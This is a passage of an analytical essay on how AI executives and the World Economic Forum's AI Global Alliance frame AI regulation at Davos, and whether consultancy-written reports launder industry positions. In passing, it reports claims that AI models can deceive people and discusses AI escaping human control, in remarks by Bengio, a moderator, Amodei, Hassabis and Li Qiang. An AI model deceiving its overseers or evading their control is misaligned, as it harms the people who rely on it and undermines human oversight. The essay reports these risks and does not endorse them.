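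The most systematic study of how AI executives write is *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025), which covers 14 essays, opinion pieces and book chapters by seven AI executives and investors. Pérez-Urbina tagged and weighted sentences that presented technology as the answer to social problems and sentences that questioned this, then subtracted the critical score from the favourable one per thousand words. On average, the texts moderately favoured technology. Ten described a near-utopian future and presented technology as the main or inevitable driver of progress. Thirteen acknowledged that AI had risks, and all thirteen then justified or resolved those risks in a way that favoured technology. The other, a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, acknowledged none.

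None of the texts is a Davos speech, and Amodei is the only one of the seven authors who appears in the table above. One of his two texts was also among the most critical in the study. A more serious problem with treating "admit the risk, then offer a technical fix" as a sign of self-interest is that Bengio does it too, saying that AI may deceive people and then proposing scientist AI. A better test is whether the fix would work and whether the speaker would also consider slowing down, liability or a ban.

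The 2026 sessions are better evidence of how regulation is framed. When the panel on building AI turned to risk, CoreWeave's chief executive named geopolitics and protectionism, which are risks to the construction of data centres. An audience member asked about water, energy and carbon, and got few specifics. Panellists at "AI Power Play, No Referees", which the Forum billed as a session about a race without rules, agreed that governments should spend more on training people. Speakers in these sessions presented the state's main role as promoting AI and supporting the people it displaces.

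Most of the firmer proposals came from people outside the AI companies. At a TIME roundtable in Davos, Bengio suggested that governments could require AI developers to carry insurance, according to Digital Watch's *Davos roundtable calls for responsible AI growth*. Insurers would then have a financial reason to find out how dangerous a model was. He also argued that rival powers could cooperate on AI as they did on nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates mentioned taxing AI to help workers. Hassabis's proposed minimum standards are the main exception from inside a frontier laboratory, and they count against the claim that all executives want to avoid regulation.

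The claim that executives speak more frankly in private about replacing workers has held up least well. Roose reported that executives expressed concern for workers during panels but described a race to replace them in private meetings. The president of the consulting firm Infosys told him that clients who once wanted to cut 5 or 10% of their staff were now asking why they couldn't manage with 1% of the people they had. Seven years later, executives were saying much of this publicly. Amodei predicted heavy job losses on stage, and BlackRock's chief operating officer told reporters that the firm wanted to grow without adding staff. Some companies may now overstate AI's role in job cuts, since two executives told Reuters that companies would use AI as an excuse for layoffs they were planning anyway.

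### The complaint that there is too much fear

Some people in government and the industry think talk of danger is the problem. Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, the Trump administration's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, called worries about job losses overblown and feared that American pessimism could cause the country to lose the AI race to China. On a podcast shortly before the meeting, Huang complained about respected academics and chief executives who tell governments end-of-the-world stories. He thought they wanted regulations that would suffocate start-ups, according to The American Vandal.

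Neither man accused Davos of promoting regulation, and the charge would be hard to prove against the 2026 meeting, where few company speakers asked for binding rules. But Huang's suspicion of chief executives who warn of danger is reasonable, since large companies can often afford to comply with rules that small ones can't. Huang also has an interest of his own, because Amodei's proposal to keep advanced chips out of China would reduce Nvidia's sales.

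## Does Davos launder industry positions or connect laboratories with governments?

The charge of laundering is that a position starts with a company that has a stake in the matter, passes through a body that people regard as neutral, and reaches officials as that body's own view. It does not apply to Amodei's request at Davos for limits on chip sales to China, because his listeners knew that he runs Anthropic and could allow for his interests.

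In open lobbying, by contrast, a company asks for something in its own name. Agenda-setting is influence over what people discuss, and Forum staff exercise it whenever they choose a panel's title and speakers, even if the panel recommends nothing. Regulatory capture is the outcome that critics fear. *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a process by which public bodies come to act for corporations rather than people. Laundering could contribute to capture, but so could donations to politicians or job offers to regulators.

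The laundering charge assumes that companies shape the Forum's work on AI, that the results carry a neutral label, and that officials adopt them because of that label. If the last assumption is false, the companies have gained respectability but no influence over the law.

### Who writes the reports

The Forum does much of its work on AI through the AI Global Alliance, which it launched in June 2023 as the AI Governance Alliance. It had about 250 members in early 2024 and now has 603, from more than 500 organisations, according to the World Economic Forum's *About the AI Global Alliance*, though another page on the same website gives more than 1,200. The members come from companies, governments, universities and civil society. One working group is for policymakers and regulators. Another brings together chief scientists and "AI producers" to develop technical safeguards for advanced models,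 so the companies that build AI have a recognised part in drafting its safeguards.

The Alliance's long list of members does not show who writes its reports. The World Economic Forum's *Our Reports* lists 19 publications or series from the Alliance and the Forum's expert councils, and 13 of them name a consultancy as a partner. Accenture worked on six, Capgemini on three, Bain on two, and Kearney and KPMG on one each. The list credits no outside firm for the Alliance's first briefing papers, but those papers name IBM Consulting and Accenture as "knowledge partners", according to the World Economic Forum. The list names no frontier laboratory as a co-author. Accenture and Bain also each have someone on the Forum's board of trustees.

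The first premise therefore holds, but mainly for consultancies, whose interests differ from the laboratories'. A laboratory may gain from weak rules on building models, but fairly complicated rules may suit a consultancy, because it earns money when other companies adopt AI and can earn more when they need help following the rules.

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook written with Capgemini, is an example of what such a partnership produces. It recommends that organisations write an "authorization profile" for each AI agent before deploying it. The profile records what the agent may do and in which workflow, who answers for it, what evidence supports its use, and when someone must renew the permission. People must also check any action with serious legal, financial or safety consequences. The advice is sensible, and some of it goes against Capgemini's interest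 in selling complex projects. For example, the playbook tells companies to use ordinary automation instead of an agent when they can specify every step in advance.

But the playbook is for organisations that already test or use agents, and it treats authorisation as the main obstacle to using more of them. It warns that many agents may run on the same model, so one flaw could affect them all at once. Its remedy is for the customer to authorise and monitor each agent separately. That leaves the work with the customer, who may well hire a consultancy to do it, rather than with the laboratory that built the model.

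Independent experts also shape some of the Forum's work. Benjamin Larsen, an AI safety lead at the Forum, said on a podcast it transcribed that Yoshua Bengio co-chairs its council on AGI with Akiko Murakami, who heads Japan's AI Safety Institute, a public body. The council publishes short papers on subjects such as human control of AI and international cooperation. Larsen also leads the Alliance's safe systems group, which was behind the Capgemini playbook, so he works with both the independent scientists and the consultants.

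### How neutral the label is

In late 2023 the Forum invited over 180 people to what it called an "impartial and inclusive summit" on governing AI, according to the World Economic Forum's *Responsible AI governance can be achieved through multistakeholder collaboration*. The Forum's reports disclose industry's role more openly than that description does. Capgemini's name is on the front of the playbook, and the head of its consulting arm, Capgemini Invent, co-signed the foreword. According to a disclaimer, the findings do not necessarily represent the views of the Forum or all its members, although the Forum "facilitated and endorsed" the process behind them. Capgemini also advertises the partnership on its own website. This openness weakens the charge that Davos launders industry positions, since laundering usually involves hiding the source.

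People who cite the report can still leave out Capgemini's name. A speechwriter who needs support for a policy can write "the World Economic Forum recommends", and the minister who gives the speech may never know that a company helped write the recommendation. The second premise is therefore weak for people who read the report but stronger for those who hear about it second-hand.

Larry Fink's two jobs make it harder to call the Forum itself impartial. He continued to run BlackRock, which holds shares in most large listed technology companies on behalf of its clients, after the trustees made him the Forum's interim co-chair (World Economic Forum, 2025). When he interviewed Satya Nadella on stage in January 2026, he was both a host of the meeting and the head of one of Microsoft's largest shareholders.

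The Forum openly gives both of Fink's titles in its closing release. Disclosure helps an audience allow for a conflict of interest but does not remove it. But holding two jobs does not prove that Fink used one to benefit the other, and the Forum may need somebody with his contacts. Semafor's *ECB chief Christine Lagarde ‘ready to serve’ World Economic Forum* (2026) reports that people credit him with making Davos relevant again. Company heads and ministers come partly because a man who manages so much money invites them, and critics dislike this.

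This conflict should end when Lagarde takes over as chair in March 2027, because a central banker has no AI shares to promote. BlackRock will still be represented on the board if its vice-chairman, Philipp Hildebrand, remains a trustee.

### Whether officials adopt the advice

The Alliance wants officials to use its work. According to the Forum's 2023 article, the Alliance aims to help decision-makers around the world "enact" better ways of governing AI. In October 2024 it addressed policymakers in the World Economic Forum's *Governance in the Age of Generative AI*, which it wrote with Accenture, whose chief responsible AI officer co-signed the foreword. The paper recommends steps that governments should take before they create new AI rules or authorities, according to a summary in an Australian online policy library. Taking these steps first may be wise, since older laws often cover new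 technology, but it also suits companies that want new laws to come later.

The Alliance's account of its work names no law or official standard that cites one of its reports. Its timeline, from June 2023 to June 2026, consists of its launch, gatherings and publications. An organisation that wants to show its influence would probably mention a law based on its advice, so the omission counts against the third premise. It does not refute the premise, because a regulator could borrow an idea without saying so. In the playbook, at least, the Alliance borrows from standard-setters, drawing on the AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and on ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI.

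Governments do take up other Forum products. According to the World Economic Forum, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Ho Chi Minh City agreed in January 2026 to use its Lighthouse Operating System, a blueprint for modernising factories and supply chains. Some officials also have close ties to the organisation. Paula Ingabire, Rwanda's minister for technology, is a trustee, and the Alliance's website features a video about her country's approach to governing AI. The Alliance could plausibly influence AI policy through such contacts, and ministers could equally influence the Alliance.

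The most likely future test of whether Davos launders industry positions is the Forum's framework for digital embassies, which are data centres abroad where a country's data stay under its own law. The Forum presented the framework in January 2026 as a way for countries with little computing capacity to access AI infrastructure, and Bain helped with a longer report on it that May. If a government adopts the framework, critics will have a case to examine. They would still need to show that officials trusted it because it came from the Forum and would have been more wary of the same proposal from Bain.

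### What researchers have found

Garsten and Sörbom offer a theory of how the Forum's name could add weight to a company's position. In their account, discretionary governance works through what they call seduction, in which the Forum's prestige attracts people to its causes. After the two researchers had lunch with the head of the business association in 2011, the waiters kept the table free for them on the following days without a reservation, because of his standing. A consultancy's proposal could gain standing from the Forum in a similar way, but their fieldwork predates the Alliance, and ministers have more reason than waiters to check who they are dealing with.

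Global health is an older example of the Forum's influence on policy. The Forum brings company heads together with ministers, promotes public-private partnerships, and helped found CEPI, a coalition that funds vaccines against epidemics. It appears to answer to nobody for this work, not even its own members. If that is also true of AI, an outsider who suspects a consultancy's draft became the Forum's advice has nobody to complain to. Weak accountability makes laundering easier to do and harder to detect, but it isn't evidence that laundering has happened.

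In the largest count of corporate influence on AI policy, Birhane and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms by which companies capture regulation and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Several of the mechanisms seem to fit Davos, including corporate sponsorship of events, hype, and governments adopting the industry's framing. But the researchers chose the articles to study the negotiations over the European Union's AI Act and the government AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, and did not select any for a connection with Davos.

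The results also depend on how Birhane and colleagues chose the articles. They took 25 from a collection they had shared among themselves because the articles concerned capture, and found the other 75 through a systematic search of Reuters coverage. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group and 3% of the second. Identifying a mechanism also takes judgement. Two people read each article separately, and for 35 of the 100 they initially had no mechanism in common, though they later discussed their differences and agreed on final labels. The researchers say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs, and their results cannot show whether any of the mechanisms changed a rule. The list is useful for deciding what to look for at Davos, but the figure of 249 does not measure how often capture happens there.

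One of their categories does not fit Davos well. They treat appeals to the national interest, including talk of an "AI race", as a narrative companies use to justify capture. But Amodei cites the race with China to ask for a new restriction that Nvidia, a far larger company than his, has good reason to oppose.

### Two rivals on one stage

Defenders of Davos can point to the session where Amodei made that argument, "The Day After AGI". He appeared with Demis Hassabis, whose Google DeepMind competes with Anthropic. They had last shared a stage in Paris the year before, according to Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor of The Economist, who moderated both conversations.

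Hassabis and Amodei agreed more than one might expect of competitors. Hassabis said that international agreement on minimum safety standards for releasing AI was "vitally needed", because the technology would cross borders and affect everyone. He also thought a slightly slower pace might be good, to give society time to prepare, but said this would take coordination. Amodei expected AI to surpass people at everything within perhaps one or two years, while Hassabis thought AGI was more like five to ten years away. Amodei said he preferred Hassabis's timeline and asked why the industry couldn't slow down to match it.

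"Well, you could just slow down," Minton Beddoes said. Amodei replied that rival countries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that an agreement to slow down would be very hard to enforce. He proposed ending sales of advanced chips to China instead. He said the competition would then be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident the two of them could work something out.

Minton Beddoes summarised the Trump administration's argument that selling the chips would tie China to American suppliers. Amodei compared this to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea because Boeing would profit from the casings. But his own plan has a large gap, because OpenAI, Meta and xAI would still be in the race even if export controls held back every Chinese developer. None of those three companies was on the stage. Hassabis did not comment on the chips.

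The two men also discussed whether AI might escape human control. Minton Beddoes pointed out that models had proved capable of deception over the previous year. Amodei said that developers could learn to control their systems, but that something might go wrong if they raced ahead without guardrails. Hassabis was sure that the technical problem could be solved with enough time and cooperation, but worried that competing projects would have neither. When Minton Beddoes suggested at the end that everyone should hope for slower progress, Hassabis said, "I would prefer that," and she told the two men that they could do something about it.

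This was open advocacy, not laundering. Viewers heard two company heads explain what they wanted under their own names, while a journalist pressed them on its obvious weakness. Viewers could also hear other companies disagree that week. Amodei wanted to restrict chips, while Jensen Huang, who sells them, urged developing countries to build AI infrastructure.

Such disagreement counts against the charge of laundering on chip exports, because a minister who hears both Amodei and Huang cannot mistake either view for the Forum's neutral advice or the industry's shared position. It counts for much less on questions where the companies agree, because nobody on stage then has a reason to point out their shared interest. Amodei and Hassabis both took it for granted that their companies would go on building more powerful systems unless others stopped too. Bengio might have challenged that, but he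 was on a different panel. Disagreement between chief executives is also no evidence of whether the reports that consultants help to write launder industry positions.

### How far the talk has gone

Defenders say that Davos connects people who would otherwise not talk, but the results of those connections can vary widely in strength. The weakest is contact, when people meet. A public statement of what someone wants or fears is stronger, followed by a commitment specific enough for others to check. The strongest is an enforced rule, because somebody can punish those who break it.

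"The Day After AGI" brought two laboratories into contact and produced some useful statements, but no commitments. Neither man offered to delay a model or named a standard that his company would meet. The session also did little to connect laboratories with governments, because no official took part. The one audience question came from the co-founder of a company building data centres in space, who asked whether the apparent absence of aliens was a bad sign for humanity.

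In *How Davos dialogue delivers* (2026), the World Economic Forum claims that the week produced concrete results in five areas, including "Real-world AI, not speculation". The results it lists in that area are an award scheme for organisations that use AI well, which had grown to 33 winners, and a paper about the winners written with Accenture. One winner, the Chinese company Ant Group, reported 90% accuracy in medical diagnosis with its AI platform. These may be real achievements, but they concern the adoption of AI and include no promises to make it safer.

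The one checkable commitment related to AI's effects was a pledge by technology companies to support 120 million workers by 2030, as part of the Forum's work on skills. However, "support" could mean anything from a long course to a short video. The pledge is voluntary, and it addresses the consequences of automation for workers without limiting what companies build.

A project against forced labour is better evidence of the Forum's convening power. Amazon, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and the International Labour Organization belong to a partnership, launched at Davos in 2025, that uses AI to search combined data for signs of forced labour in supply chains. Within a year, this partnership of rival companies and a United Nations agency had published a paper and described a trial in Thailand. The conversations about AI risk have led to nothing comparable, and cooperation there would mean giving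 up some advantage over competitors.

The most senior warning about AI at a Forum event in 2026 came from outside the industry, when China's premier, Li Qiang, opened the Forum's separate summer meeting in Dalian on 24 June. According to the official text, *Address by H.E. Li Qiang Premier of the State Council* (Li, 2026), he said that the risks of losing control of AI were mounting and that the fallout could be severe without adequate governance. Hürriyet Daily News' *Artificial intelligence hopes meet global risks at Summer Davos* led with the warning, although most of the speech was about China's economy and its attractions for foreign investors. Li also promised that China would take part in governing AI "in a responsible and constructive manner", which is too general for anyone to say later that China broke the promise.

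Li also complained about technological "walls, barriers and blockades", which presumably include the chip controls that Amodei wants. The Forum had given both sides of that dispute a platform, though five months and several thousand miles apart. The Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng was at Davos in January, the same week that Amodei called an enforceable agreement with China very hard to reach. Defenders of Davos hope for private conversations of the kind that He Lifeng and Amodei could have had there about what such an agreement would require, but the public would have no way of knowing whether the two men spoke.

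None of these exchanges has produced an enforced rule on AI, and the Forum has no power to make one. Defenders can fairly say that this is a job for governments. But the Forum set itself a higher standard in its 2023 article, published shortly after governments signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety at a British summit. It said that declarations alone were "not sufficient" and that the real work lay in the action that followed.
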